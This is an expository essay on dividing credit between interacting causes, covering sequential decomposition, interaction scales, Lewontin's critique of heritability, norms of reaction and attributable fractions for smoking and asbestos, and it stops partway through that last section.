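# Apportioning credit between interacting causes, from heritability to growth accounting

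## What it means to give a cause its share

Apportioning credit between causes means dividing an effect among the causes that produced it together. Geneticists attempt it when they ask how much of a trait comes from genes and how much from the environment. Courts attempt it when two firms have polluted the same river, and historians when they argue over whether invasion or internal decay did more to bring down Rome. The question is nearly always how much of a change in the result is due to each of two things that changed. Sometimes it has one correct answer. Often it has several, and which one gets published depends on a convention that nobody deliberately chose. In some cases it has no answer until the person asking specifies something more.

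### One table, two orders

In an invented example, a field yields 10 sacks of grain with no treatment, 20 with fertiliser alone (cause A), 30 with irrigation alone (cause B) and 80 with both. Any discussion of two causes needs at least four figures like these, one for each combination.

| | Without B | With B |
|---|---|---|
| Without A | 10 | 30 |
| With A | 20 | 80 |

The contrast to be explained is between the untreated field, which yields 10 sacks, and the field with both fertiliser and irrigation, which yields 80. The untreated field is the baseline from which the farmer measures every gain. The marginal effect of a cause is the difference it makes while the other cause stays the same. Fertiliser adds 10 sacks on dry land (20 − 10) and 50 on irrigated land (80 − 30). Irrigation adds 20 sacks without fertiliser (30 − 10) and 60 with it (80 − 20). Two causes interact when the effect of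 one depends on the level of the other. The size of the interaction here is 40 sacks, which is the difference between the two marginal effects of either cause (50 − 10 or 60 − 20).

The usual way to divide the gain of 70 sacks is a sequential split, which adds the causes to the baseline one at a time and credits each with the resulting rise in the total. If fertiliser comes first, it gets 10 and irrigation gets 60. If irrigation comes first, it gets 20 and fertiliser gets 50. Both splits add up to 70 and neither contains a mistake. Yet one farmer can report that irrigation accounted for 86% of the gain, while a neighbour with an identical field reports that fertiliser accounted for 71%. The splits differ because 40 of the sacks appear only when both treatments are used, and the method credits them to whichever treatment is added second.

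Biewen (2013), in *Additive Decompositions with Interaction Effects*, writes the four cells as f₀₀, f₁₀, f₀₁ and f₁₁, with a 1 for each cause that is present. The two orders are then

f₁₁ − f₀₀ = (f₁₀ − f₀₀) + (f₁₁ − f₁₀), with A first, and

f₁₁ − f₀₀ = (f₀₁ − f₀₀) + (f₁₁ − f₀₁), with B first.

Biewen proves that sequential splits agree across all orders if and only if every interaction is zero, so running the split in both orders is an easy way to check for interactions. In real data, the results can differ greatly. After reunification in 1990, unemployment in East Germany rose steeply and the income gap between people with and without jobs widened. In Biewen's analysis, the extra unemployment has almost no effect on the income distribution under the near-socialist pay structure of 1990, when losing a job cost little income, but an extreme effect under the pay structure of a few years later.

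Sometimes the causes were introduced in a known order. If the farmer fertilised one year and added irrigation the next, then 10 and 60 are the sacks each step added at the time. Those are true marginal effects, but they don't make irrigation six times the cause that fertiliser was, because the 60-sack gain depended on the fertiliser already in the ground. *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (2021) makes the same point with instant coffee, which needs both powder and water. A sequential split credits the pleasure of the cup to whichever was added second.

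Biewen's remedy is to report the interaction separately, with 10 sacks for fertiliser, 20 for irrigation and 40 for the two jointly. This does not depend on order, and it is more informative than either sequential split because a reader can reconstruct both from it. It does still depend on the baseline. Fertiliser adds 10 sacks to the untreated field's yield of 10, but removing it from the fully treated field lowers the yield of 80 by 50. Removing irrigation instead lowers it by 60, and removing both lowers it by 70. The separate effects therefore exceed the total by 40 sacks when measured from the fully treated field, whereas they fall short of it by 40 when measured from the untreated one.

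Changing the baseline can even turn a contribution from positive to negative. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues, 2026) examines the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, a standard tool in economics that divides a gap between two groups into a part due to their differing characteristics and a part due to the same characteristics having different consequences in each group. Among intensive-care patients with a moderately raised heart rate, the rate of death in hospital was an estimated 3.5 percentage points higher for men than for women. Men's condition at admission added 2.1 points to the gap when women were the reference group, but reduced it by 0.7 points when men were, though the 0.7 was not statistically distinguishable from zero. When Quintero and colleagues applied the ordinary linear version of the method to 139 subsets of patients, the sign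 changed in 27, but the change passed a 5% significance test in only 2. Reversals do happen, but many of those found with the linear method may be noise.

### Differences, ratios and travel times

The calculations so far measured effects as differences, that is, on the additive scale. Many people prefer ratios. Fertiliser doubles the yield and irrigation triples it, so if the two combined without interacting, the field with both would yield six times the baseline, or 60 sacks. It yields eight times the baseline, so some interaction remains, but much less than on the additive scale. Taking logarithms turns ratios into differences, so this is also called the log scale. On this scale, fertiliser's share of the gain is 33% if it comes first and 47% if it comes second, compared with 14% and 71% on the additive scale. Irrigation now has the larger share in both orders.

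If the field with both treatments had yielded exactly 60 sacks, there would be no interaction on the log scale and an interaction of 20 sacks on the additive scale. If it had yielded 40, there would be no interaction on the additive scale, but on the log scale each treatment would reduce the other's effect. No yield would remove the interaction on both scales. The primer *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* gives the general rule that if both factors affect the outcome, the effect of one varies with the other on at least one of the two scales.

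Other scales can turn synergy into interference. If the four numbers are speeds in kilometres per hour, a journey of 240 kilometres takes 24, 12, 8 and 3 hours. A alone saves 12 hours, B alone saves 16, and both together save 21, well short of the 28 that adding would give. The larger credit now goes to whichever cause comes first, although only the scale has changed. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) also uses a driving example, in which speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h over 100 kilometres saves half an hour, while speeding up from 60 to 70 saves only about 14 minutes.

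The log scale shows synergy and the travel-time scale shows interference, so there must be a scale between them on which the two causes add up. For these numbers it is roughly the outcome raised to the power −0.28, with the sign flipped so that larger outcomes still have larger values. Statisticians call an interaction removable if such a change of scale eliminates it. Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of interaction*, warn against choosing a scale that nobody can interpret just because it makes the effects additive. Their example is the cube root, which makes sense if the outcome is a volume but hardly otherwise. Similarly, a farmer who sells sacks has no use for the number of sacks raised to the power −0.28.

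Unlike the farmer, who knows which scale determines his income, psychologists often don't know which scale matters. In *On interpretation of interactions*, Loftus (1978) considered an invented memory experiment in which people seem to forget faster in one condition than in another, judging by the percentage of correct answers. The experimenter cares about the quality of the information in memory, but nobody knows how quality translates into correct answers. Loftus drew four curves that might link the two. The difference in forgetting remains under two of them, disappears under a third and reverses under the fourth. More than thirty years later, Wagenmakers and colleagues showed graphs of made-up experiments to 100 people, mostly psychology students and professors. Four of them recognised the interaction that a change of scale could remove.

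Large datasets don't solve this problem, because they make even a small artefact of scale highly significant. Costantino, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests*, studied about 300,000 people in UK Biobank, a British health database. They used polygenic scores, which add up many small genetic effects on a trait into one number. The effect of such a score on height in centimetres differed between men and women with a p-value of 2 × 10⁻²⁹, but on the log scale the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.09). The likely reason is that a gene variant that makes everyone 1% taller adds more centimetres to men, who are taller on average. Across 32 traits, 23% of the significant interactions with sex lost significance on the log scale, and 46% did so under at least one power transformation. The second figure is less reliable, since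 trying many powers gives an interaction many chances to lose significance.

An interaction that reverses the direction of an effect is non-removable, because no rescaling that preserves order can undo the reversal. Suppose the field with both treatments yielded only 25 sacks. Fertiliser would then raise the yield from 10 to 20 sacks on dry land but lower it from 30 to 25 on irrigated land. Berrington de González and Cox give an example from a British cohort study of hormone replacement therapy. Among women of normal weight, users of one form of the therapy had 1.54 times the endometrial cancer risk of never-users. Among obese women, the ratio was 0.67. Such reversals are relatively rare, and Berrington de González and Cox would not reserve the word "interaction" for them, because that would overlook cases where a treatment works in the same direction for everyone but much more strongly for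 some.

Water alone makes no instant coffee, and no change of scale can turn exactly zero into something, so in theory the interaction is non-removable. But Wagenmakers and colleagues class such cases as borderline, because an experimenter who measures a very small effect can seldom be sure that it is really zero.

### Three questions in the same words

"How much was due to A?" can mean "How much does A add, given what B is doing?" This is A's marginal effect. On the field, fertiliser adds 10 sacks without irrigation and 50 with it, and a farmer deciding whether to buy fertiliser needs only the figure that applies to their land. Northcott (2008), in *Weighted Explanations in History*, defines the strength of a cause along these lines, as the level of the effect with the cause minus its level with a stated alternative, all else being equal. The alternative has to be stated because it is often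 not just the absence of the cause. For example, how much a substitute adds to a team depends on which player they replace.

We can also ask what share of one past outcome A produced. Suppose the four numbers are instead the percentages of patients who recover, A and B are two drugs, and a patient who took both got well. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome*, separate this backward-looking question about the causes of an effect from the forward-looking one about the effects of a cause. The traditional legal test for the backward-looking question is whether the outcome would have happened but for the cause. If the groups of patients are comparable and neither drug ever prevents a recovery, then out of every 80 patients who recover on both drugs, 50 would not have recovered without A and 60 would not have recovered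 without B. A was therefore necessary in 62.5% of these recoveries and B in 75%, which adds up to 137.5%.

The excess comes from patients who needed both drugs and are therefore counted once for each. Out of 100 patients, 20 would recover on A alone and 30 on B alone, and the 10 who would recover with no drug are in both groups, so at most 40 would recover with one drug or none. At least 40 of the 80 recoveries therefore required both drugs. Splitting the credit for these recoveries requires a rule, which cannot be derived from recovery rates, however precise they are. Luo and colleagues therefore make the apportionment rule an explicit part of their method. They also describe a cruder rule used by online advertisers, which gives all the credit to the last advert a customer clicked before buying, even though earlier display adverts make people more responsive to the search adverts that follow.

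The question may instead be about variation in a population. Suppose every farm in a valley irrigates and half of them also fertilise, so that yields are either 30 or 80 sacks. Fertiliser then accounts for all of the variation and irrigation for none, although no farm could get 80 sacks without irrigating. Heritability is a share of this type, and it depends on how common each cause is in the population.

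### When effects add, and when they don't

Shares are easy to assign when effects add. If the field with both treatments had yielded 40 sacks, fertiliser would be worth 10 and irrigation 20, whichever came first and whether we added treatments or removed them. Measured in sacks, fertiliser would then have produced a third of the gain. Lewontin (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, a reprint of a 1974 essay, uses the example of two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can fairly measure their contributions by counting the bricks each has laid. If one man lays all the bricks and his partner makes the mortar, comparing the amount of mortar with the amount of brick doesn't show how much of the wall each man built. Lewontin concludes that when causes interact, nobody can quantify how much each contributed to a single event.

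That seems right about shares, but it goes too far if it also covers marginal effects. Northcott uses the Nazi rise to power as an example, with illustrative numbers. Given mass unemployment, Hitler's charisma and widespread anti-Semitism, the probability of a Nazi government is 0.8. Without the unemployment it is 0.1, without the charisma 0.2, and without the anti-Semitism 0.3. The strength of each cause is the drop in probability when it is removed, so the three strengths are 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. They sum to 1.8, which would be impossible for shares of a whole, but each strength is a separate comparison with the other two causes in place, and such comparisons need not sum to any particular total. Northcott treats Waterloo the same way. If neither the British nor the Prussians could have beaten Napoleon alone, then removing either army loses the battle, so each made all the difference, regardless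 of its size.

Philosophers disagree about whether such numbers measure degrees of causation. Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025) argue in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute* that one particular event is never more of a cause than another. Part of their case is that rival measures conflict. Oxygen counts as more of a cause of a forest fire than lightning if the measure is how necessary each was, but as less of one if the measure is how close each came to being sufficient. They would rather people named the quantity they care about. For example, one person's toxic waste may have caused more of a lake's pollution than another's, and they see no need to add that it was more of a cause. Baron and colleagues accept that the underlying quantities are real, so the disagreement is mostly about what to call the numbers.

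Irrigation and fertiliser can be ranked on this field without giving either a share. Irrigation adds more than fertiliser whether each is applied first (20 sacks against 10) or second (60 against 50). Both results follow from the field yielding 30 sacks with irrigation alone and 20 with fertiliser alone, so the ranking holds on every scale that keeps larger yields larger, as long as the two are compared in the same position. "Which did more?" can therefore have a firm answer even when "how much of it did each do?" has none. The ranking applies only to these doses, since doubling the fertiliser would change the yields.

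## Genes and environment: Lewontin's critique of heritability

A woman's height can't be divided into 150 centimetres from her genes and 15 from her upbringing, because without either she would have no height at all. Geneticists therefore ask about differences between people, and define heritability as the fraction of a trait's variance in a given population that is statistically due to genetic differences. This fraction depends on how common each cause is, as fertiliser's share does in the irrigated valley.

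Lewontin, an American geneticist, thought that many people who used heritability had lost sight of this. He wrote the 1974 essay with the two wall-builders as part of a dispute about race and intelligence. Five years earlier, the psychologist Arthur Jensen had claimed that the gap in average IQ between black and white Americans was largely genetic. Shen and Feldman (2022), in *Diversity and its causes*, trace that claim to the high estimated heritability of IQ among white people. In his essay, Lewontin criticizes a more general mistake, the belief that a highly heritable trait is hard to change. A trait can have a heritability of 1 and still respond to a simple change in the environment. Phenylketonuria, for example, is an inherited disorder that causes brain damage, but a special diet from birth prevents most of the damage.

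### Dividing up the variance

The variance of a trait is the average squared difference between each individual's value and the population mean. In an invented example, a plant species has two genotypes (genetic types) and grows in two environments. The figures are grams of seed per plant.

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Genotype 1 | 10 | 20 |
| Genotype 2 | 10 | 40 |

The genotypes yield the same amount in environment 1, but genotype 2 yields twice as much as genotype 1 in environment 2, so no change of scale can remove the interaction.

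Suppose the two genotypes are equally common and half the plants of each genotype grow in each environment. The analysis of variance starts by splitting each plant's distance from the mean into parts. Lewontin writes the split as

Y − m = (G − m) + (E − m) + GE + e.

Y is the plant's yield and m is the population mean. G is the average yield of all plants with the same genotype, and E is the average yield of all plants in the same environment. GE is the part of the average for that combination of genotype and environment that G and E don't account for. The last term, e, covers differences between plants with the same genotype and environment, and this example has none.

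The population mean here is 20 grams. A plant of genotype 2 in environment 2 yields 40 grams, which is 20 above the mean. Its genotype averages 25 grams, which accounts for 5 of the 20, and its environment averages 30, which accounts for another 10. The remaining 5 are due to the interaction between genotype and environment.

Squaring each part and averaging over all the plants gives the variances. The two genotypes average 15 and 25 grams, each 5 away from the mean, so the genetic variance is 25. The two environments average 10 and 30, so the environmental variance is 100. The interaction is 5 grams up or down for every plant, which adds another 25. The total is 150, which geneticists call the phenotypic variance because the phenotype is the trait as it appears. In general,

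V(P) = V(G) + V(E) + V(G×E) + 2Cov(G, E),

where V(E) includes the leftover variation e. The last term is the covariance of genes and environment, and it is zero here because both genotypes are spread evenly over the environments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Heritability* gives a case where it is positive: plants with genes for large size also send their roots or seeds into richer soil, and this increases the variation in height.

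Broad-sense heritability is then the ratio V(G)/V(P), here 25/150, or about 17%. Narrow-sense heritability counts only additive genetic variance, the part that arises when each copy of a gene variant adds a fixed amount to the trait. If one copy of a variant makes a plant as tall as two copies do, some of the genetic variance is not additive. Breeders want the narrow version because it predicts how closely offspring will resemble their parents.

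Nobody can grow copies of a person in several environments, so researchers have traditionally estimated human heritability from the resemblance between relatives. Identical twins share essentially all their genes and fraternal twins about half, and the standard calculation assumes that both kinds share their home environment equally. It estimates a trait's heritability by subtracting the correlation between fraternal twins from the correlation between identical twins and doubling the result. In the encyclopedia's example, height correlates at 0.95 for identical twins and 0.55 for fraternal twins, which gives a heritability of 2 × (0.95 − 0.55) = 0.8. The formula has no term for interaction between genes and environment. It also ignores non-additive genetic variance, which is why the geneticist Douglas Falconer, after whom it is named, rejected it after introducing it informally.

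### Three heritabilities from the same four yields

Now suppose the plants spread differently over the two environments, with the two genotypes still equally common in each.

| Plants in environment 2 | V(G) | V(E) | V(G×E) | V(P) | Heritability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 36 | 9 | 46 | 2% |
| 50% | 25 | 100 | 25 | 150 | 17% |
| 90% | 81 | 36 | 9 | 126 | 64% |

If p is the fraction of plants in environment 2, heritability is p/(5 − 4p), which rises from 0 to 1 as p does. Changing p doesn't change what either genotype yields in either environment, but a botanist surveying the first population would report that genes hardly matter, and one surveying the third would report that they matter more than anything else.

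The credit given to each cause changes even for a single plant. When half the population lives in each environment, a plant that yields 40 grams is 20 grams above the mean, and 5 of those 20 count as genetic. When 90% of the plants live in environment 2, the mean is 28 grams, so the same plant is only 12 above it. Its genotype now accounts for 9 of the 12, its environment for 2 and the interaction for 1.

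The environmental variance also depends on how common each genotype is. With the two environments equally common, it is 36 if a tenth of the plants have genotype 2 and 196 if nine tenths do, because genotype 2 responds much more strongly to the better environment. Lewontin concludes that the apparent separation of causes is "a pure illusion", since the distribution of environments affects the genetic variance and the distribution of genotypes affects the environmental variance.

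The genetic variance can differ greatly from the variation that would remain if everyone had the same environment. Lewontin found that Jensen's article treated the two as the same. In the example population with 10% of plants in environment 2, the genetic variance is 1 and the total variance is 46. Moving every plant to environment 1 would reduce the total to 0. Moving every plant to environment 2 would raise it to 100, because the genotypes differ by 20 grams there. Removing all genetic variation can also raise the total. If half the plants live in each environment and a breeder replaces them all with genotype 2, the variance rises from 150 to 225.

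Replacing genotype 1 with genotype 2 adds nothing to the yield in environment 1 and 20 grams in environment 2, wherever the other plants grow. Northcott (2008), in *Can ANOVA measure causal strength?*, argues that the analysis of variance is the wrong tool for measuring how strong a cause is. The marginal effects in the table measure this better, since we can calculate them without information about the rest of the population.

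### Norms of reaction

A norm of reaction is a curve showing what trait one genotype produces in each environment. Each of the two rows in the plant table is a very short norm of reaction. Lewontin argues that these curves are the real object of study, and that researchers who use the analysis of variance replace them with something else "almost without noticing it".

Lewontin distinguishes choosing between alternative causes from dividing credit among causes that act together, two tasks that people confuse. A doctor may need to find out whether a child's disorder comes from a single rare gene or from an unlucky combination of common genes and circumstances, and evidence can in principle decide between these alternatives. But every child's height comes from genes and environment acting together, so there are no alternatives to decide between. The analysis of variance appears to avoid this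 problem by dividing up deviations from the mean, but Lewontin has two main objections to the result.

One problem with the analysis of variance is that it measures every effect in units of the trait. If the environmental part of a plant's deviation from the mean is only a few grams, the environments may have been nearly alike, or they may have been very different and the plants did not respond. A small genetic variance is just as ambiguous, because the genes may have little influence on the trait, or they may have a strong influence but be the same in every individual. In both cases, the two explanations have opposite implications for anyone who wants to change the trait.

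Lewontin's other complaint is that the analysis is local, meaning it describes one population in one range of environments. In one of his sketches of hypothetical norms of reaction, the curves of two genotypes both rise with temperature and cross in the middle. If all temperatures are equally common, the genotypes have the same average and the genetic variance is zero, although they differ at every temperature but one. If most of the population lives in the cold, one genotype is consistently better, and the analysis yields a strong genetic effect and very little interaction.

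Curves of this kind have been measured, at least for flies. Lewontin plots data that Dobzhansky and Spassky published in 1944 on how well the larvae of different fruit-fly strains survived at 16.5, 21 and 25.5°C. A few strains did badly at every temperature, but survival in most of the others varied with temperature, and many of the curves cross. Lewontin and his student Anand Gupta later ran a similar experiment on the number of bristles on the flies' undersides. Shen and Feldman report that temperature also affected the strains differently in that experiment.

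Lewontin allows one exception, when the curves are parallel. The difference between two genotypes is then the same in every environment, so an analysis of any one population reveals something general. The causes add, as forces do in physics. The philosopher Elliott Sober later emphasized this contrast between causes that add and causes that interact. Heritability would still vary with the population, because even if the size of each effect in grams is fixed, the genetic share of the variance falls when environments become more diverse.

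### Bright rats and dull rats

The most widely cited example of heredity and environment interacting comes from rats. Researchers at McGill University had bred two lines over many generations, one from rats that made few errors in mazes and the other from rats that made many. In 1958 Cooper and Zubek reported an experiment in which they raised young rats of both lines either in bare cages or in cages full of ramps, tunnels and other objects. They compared these rats with others of both lines from ordinary laboratory cages. These are the average numbers of maze errors each group made.

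| | Restricted | Normal | Enriched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright line | 169.7 | 117.0 | 111.2 |
| Dull line | 169.5 | 164.0 | 119.7 |

In normal cages the dull rats made 47 more errors than the bright ones. In restricted cages the difference vanished, and in enriched cages it was 8.5 errors, which was not statistically significant. Compared with normal cages, enrichment reduced the dull line's errors by 44.3 and the bright line's by only 5.8, while restriction added 52.7 errors for the bright line and only 5.5 for the dull.

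Someone who saw only the normal cages would have attributed the whole difference between the two averages to breeding, but would have seen little sign of its effect in the restricted cages. In a population divided equally among the six groups, the line would account for 12% of the variance between the group averages, the cage for 72% and the interaction for 15%. Moving rats from one type of cage to another would change those percentages.

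The experiment is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Wahlsten (1994), in *The Intelligence of Heritability*, points out that the test for interaction across all six groups narrowly missed significance (p = 0.054). The normally reared rats also came from an earlier study, three generations before the others. And the lines might have tied in the restricted cages partly because of the scoring, if 170 errors is about as badly as a rat can do on these mazes. The lines could then differ in ability but not in errors, which is the problem Loftus raised about memory tests.

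Wahlsten has a better example, in which the order of two mouse strains in aggression reversed between laboratories, so no rescaling of aggression could make the results additive. In 1942 John Paul Scott and Benson Ginsburg separately reported on fighting in the same two inbred strains. In Scott's laboratory, C57BL mice never attacked, while C3H mice usually started a fight. In Ginsburg's, the C57BL mice won every encounter. Ginsburg later traced the discrepancy to small differences in how the two laboratories had handled the mice before weaning.

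### Are interactions large enough to matter?

Scientists were arguing about gene-environment interaction well before the rat experiments. *R. A. Fisher, Lancelot Hogben, and the origin(s) of genotype-environment interaction* (2008) traces the dispute to Fisher and Hogben, who approached interaction with different problems in mind. Fisher, a founder of population genetics who had invented the analysis of variance, wanted to divide the variation in a population between nature and nurture. He treated interaction as a statistical matter that arose when he did this. Hogben, an experimental embryologist as well as a statistician, wanted to know how variation arises as organisms develop, so he focused on how genotype and environment combine in that process. They debated how much interaction mattered, and the same disagreement resurfaced in the IQ controversy of the 1970s.

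Fisher's successors can reply to Lewontin that curves may cross in theory but interactions are usually small in practice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many evolutionary biologists assume that the interaction and covariance terms are generally small. The philosopher Neven Sesardic, Lewontin's most persistent critic, also holds that additivity is not especially rare. Oftedal's *Heritability and Genetic Causation* (2005) finds little direct evidence for this claim. Sesardic mostly cites behaviour geneticists who say that interactions are hard to find, and several of them were repeating a customary assumption. Oftedal also grants that Lewontin's evidence comes from flies and plants, and that nobody knows whether human behaviour follows the same pattern.

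Lewontin had anticipated the reply, arguing that a population living in a narrow range of environments will show little interaction even if the curves diverge widely outside that range. In the plant example, with 90% of the plants in environment 2, interaction makes up only 7% of the variance, which many researchers would ignore. Yet the advantage of genotype 2 falls from 20 grams in environment 2 to nothing in environment 1. Another common defence is that an additive model is a good first approximation, like the first terms of a power series. Lewontin answers that those terms are accurate near the point around which the series is expanded, so the analogy implies that the additive result is also local.

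Low statistical power is another reason researchers so often fail to find interactions. Power is the probability that a test will detect a real effect. *Insensitivity of the analysis of variance to heredity-environment interaction* (1990) compares several simple models in which the effects of heredity and environment do not add, and finds that the standard test has much less power to detect the interaction than to detect the main effects. Suppose one strain of mice beats another by 10 points in one environment and by 20 in the other, which is a large interaction. The average advantage is 15 points, and the interaction is the difference between the two advantages, which is 10. With equal groups, the standard error of that difference is twice the standard error of the average. The main effect is therefore three times as large as the interaction relative to its standard error, and a researcher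 would need nine times as many mice to detect the interaction equally well.

Wahlsten describes an experiment that ran into this difficulty. His laboratory grafted ovaries between mice and fostered the pups at birth to separate the effects of the mother's womb from those of her care. The team expected a poor maternal environment to harm inbred mice more than hybrids. Over two years they tested 337 mice, an average of 21 per group. Some main effects were large, but the interactions were usually not statistically significant. Wahlsten doesn't accept this as evidence that the effects add, and with groups of that size he is right not to. But a test that would probably miss an interaction also gives no reason to think there is one.

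Wahlsten also objects to removing interactions by changing the scale. Suppose a behavioural score is the product of a hereditary value H and an environmental value E. Two strains in the same environment then differ by E × (H₁ − H₂), so the measured difference depends on which environment the experiment used, even if it was held constant. Taking logarithms would make the two causes add, but Wahlsten says this could obscure the truth. That seems too strong as a general rule, because if the score really is a product, the log scale describes it simply. The log scale would mislead someone deciding where to spend money on schooling, though, because a pupil's gain in actual points would still depend on H.

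### What a local answer is good for

Lewontin ended by calling on geneticists to stop refining their estimates of "useless quantities". Sesardic's main reply is that if genetic differences affect yield in a particular population and set of environments, they are causes of the variation there, whatever would happen elsewhere.

Oftedal thinks Sesardic is right about this, and compares the situation to pressing a key to move a cursor on a screen. The key press causes the movement, although it would do nothing with different wiring or software. People normally take the wiring for granted and call the key press the cause, and Sesardic treats the existing range of environments in the same way. Lewontin wants to know what would happen if the environments changed, which is the right question for anyone thinking of reforming schools. Someone who only wants to know why yields differ in this valley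 this year can take the existing environments for granted.

Sesardic adds that an estimate should carry over to populations that are not very different from the original. That is only partly true in the plant example. Heritability goes from 17% to 20% if the fraction in environment 2 rises from 50% to 55%, but from 64% to 79% if the fraction rises from 90% to 95%. Oftedal's more basic doubt is that nobody can judge whether two environments are close for something like IQ, because nobody knows which features of the environment matter. Families of the same social class may differ in ways that have large effects.

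Local estimates of heritability are most useful to breeders. If a farmer breeds only from the best animals, the improvement in the next generation is roughly the narrow-sense heritability multiplied by the parents' advantage over the herd average. With a heritability of 0.4, parents that average 10 kilograms above the herd average should have offspring about 4 kilograms above it. The farmer will raise the new animals much as he raised the old ones, so he doesn't need to know what would happen on another farm. Lewontin accepted predictions of this kind as legitimate but thought them unimportant for humans, whose societies change far faster than their genes.

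A local answer does not explain a gap between two groups, which is what Jensen wanted to use it for. In one of Lewontin's thought experiments, a gardener sows seed from the same genetically varied stock in two pots of washed sand, and feeds one pot a full nutrient solution and the other a solution without nitrogen. All the plants within a pot have the same environment, so the differences among them are genetic, but the difference between the pots is entirely due to nitrogen. Shen and Feldman also describe the opposite case, in which two populations are each so inbred that they have no genetic variation. Heritability within each population is zero, but the difference between them may be entirely genetic.

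Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, shares Lewontin's distrust of heritability but disputes his handling of the pots. Lewontin says that heritability within each pot is 1. Taylor says it is 0, because if the gardener sowed the pot again with fresh seed, the new plants' heights would not correlate with those of the old plants. The two disagree about the definition of heritability, which Taylor ties to what would recur if someone grew the same varieties again. If heritability is defined as a ratio of variances, Lewontin's figure is correct.

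Taylor's deeper objection is that an "environmental effect" in the analysis of variance is only a difference between average yields in different places, and finding one does not reveal what about the places mattered. In another of Lewontin's examples, two plant varieties grow side by side in four pots of different soil. Taylor reads rough heights off the drawing and gets 4, 7, 2 and 1 for one variety and 3, 3, 1 and 1 for the other. Lewontin calls the gap between the varieties entirely genetic, since both had the same four soils. But the gap is 1, 4, 1 and 0 in the four pots, so either different genes matter in different soils or the same genes have different effects. Taylor thinks that Lewontin's own graphs hide this difficulty. Researchers can plot a curve against temperature only if they already know that temperature is the factor to plot, and in studying human behaviour, most of the work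 is finding that factor.

Freese (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the social complexities of genetic causation*, agrees with much of Lewontin's case but rejects his claim that heritability is useless. Estimates for one population are meaningful as long as people read them as applying only to that population. High estimates for many traits have also made some social scientists less reluctant to consider genes at all. More importantly, Freese argues that people's genes help determine their environments. He compares this to a plant whose genotype affects how sandy its soil is. Suppose researchers discover a treatment that works only for patients who follow a complicated daily routine, and that the ability to stick to routines is partly inherited. The treatment might then make the disease more heritable, through genes that have nothing to do with the illness itself.

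Lewontin had already noticed an ugly example of this. Genes affect skin colour, skin colour affects who gets hired, and hiring affects income. An analysis of variance would show that economic success is partly heritable, even though ending discrimination would break the link. The genes do affect income in such a society, so they count as a cause in Sesardic's local sense, but few people who read that income is heritable would guess that discrimination was the reason.

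### Partitioning the curves themselves

Biologists can now measure norms of reaction and divide up the variance of the curves. De Villemereuil and Chevin set out a general method in *Partitioning the phenotypic and genetic variances of reaction norms*. They average the curves of all the genotypes and attribute the variance along this average curve to plasticity, the capacity of a trait to respond to the environment. They count the remaining variance that genotype and environment can predict as genetic, and divide it into differences between the genotypes' overall averages and differences in how the genotypes respond to the environment.

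Counting the interaction as genetic raises the genetic share in the plant example, but the share still depends on how many plants are in each environment. With 10%, 50% and 90% of the plants in environment 2, it is 22%, 33% and 71%. Counting the interaction this way is also a convention. De Villemereuil and Chevin note that other biologists have counted it as environmental.

Their formulas show where the dependence on the population comes from. When the curves are straight lines, the interaction variance is the variance of the genotypes' slopes multiplied by the variance of the environment. In the plant example, moving from environment 1 to environment 2 adds 10 grams for genotype 1 and 30 for genotype 2, and the variance of those two slopes is 100. If environment 1 counts as 0 and environment 2 as 1, the variance of the environment is 0.09, 0.25 or 0.09 in the three populations. Multiplying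 each by 100 gives the 9, 25 and 9 in the earlier table. The slopes are the same in all three populations, so the interaction variance changes only with how the plants are divided between the two environments.

The same issue arises when de Villemereuil and Chevin ask how much of a trait's plasticity is due to the slope of its response curve and how much to the bend. Take a trait equal to ε + ε², where ε is a measure of the environment with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If the environments follow a normal distribution, the slope accounts for 33% of the plastic variance and the bend for 67%. If they are spread evenly over a fixed range, the slope accounts for 56% and the bend for 44%. The response curve is the same in both cases, but the normal distribution includes more extreme environments, where the squared term dominates. The split also depends on which environment one uses as the reference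 point, although the total plastic variance does not.

So partitioning the curves still produces shares that depend on the population, but it also estimates the curves, which are more useful than the shares. The four plant yields are enough to calculate the heritability for any mixture of genotypes and environments, including mixtures that don't exist yet, but no one could work out any of the yields just from knowing that heritability was 17%. The method can also test Lewontin's exception, because the variance from differing responses is zero only if the curves are parallel.

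To measure a norm of reaction, a biologist has to know which feature of the environment to record and has to observe related or identical genotypes across a range of its values. Such data are easier to get from flies than from people. The method also assumes that genotypes and environments are uncorrelated, so it doesn't work for Freese's plant, which changes its own soil. Lewontin thought that measuring norms of reaction for complex human traits was impossible, because nobody can raise the same genotype in a variety of environments.

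## Lung cancer from smoking and asbestos, in a population and in one worker

Epidemiologists can find large groups of men with each combination of smoking and asbestos exposure, whereas geneticists can't raise the same child in two environments. In 1979 Hammond, Selikoff and Seidman compared North American insulation workers, who handled asbestos, with more than 73,000 men from an American Cancer Society study. The comparison men had no more than a high school education and had worked around dust, fumes or similar hazards, but not as insulators. The table gives lung cancer deaths per 100,000 man-years, roughly the number of deaths in a year among 100,000 men.

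| | No asbestos | Asbestos |
|---|---|---|
| Never smoked | 11.3 | 58.4 |
| Smoked | 122.6 | 601.6 |

Virginia Commonwealth University gives students a rounded version of these rates and asks whether tobacco or asbestos is associated with most lung cancer. The answer is tobacco, largely because far more people smoke than work with asbestos, but the table doesn't show how many people do either. It is harder to say how much each cause contributed to lung cancer among the men who both smoked and worked with asbestos.

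### Deaths that count twice

The attributable fraction is the share of cases among exposed people that would not have occurred without the exposure. If the insulation workers who smoked had never smoked, their death rate would have been 58.4 instead of 601.6, or 90% lower. If they had smoked but never worked with asbestos, the rate would have been 122.6, or 80% lower. The two fractions add up to 170%, although removing both exposures would prevent only 98% of the deaths.

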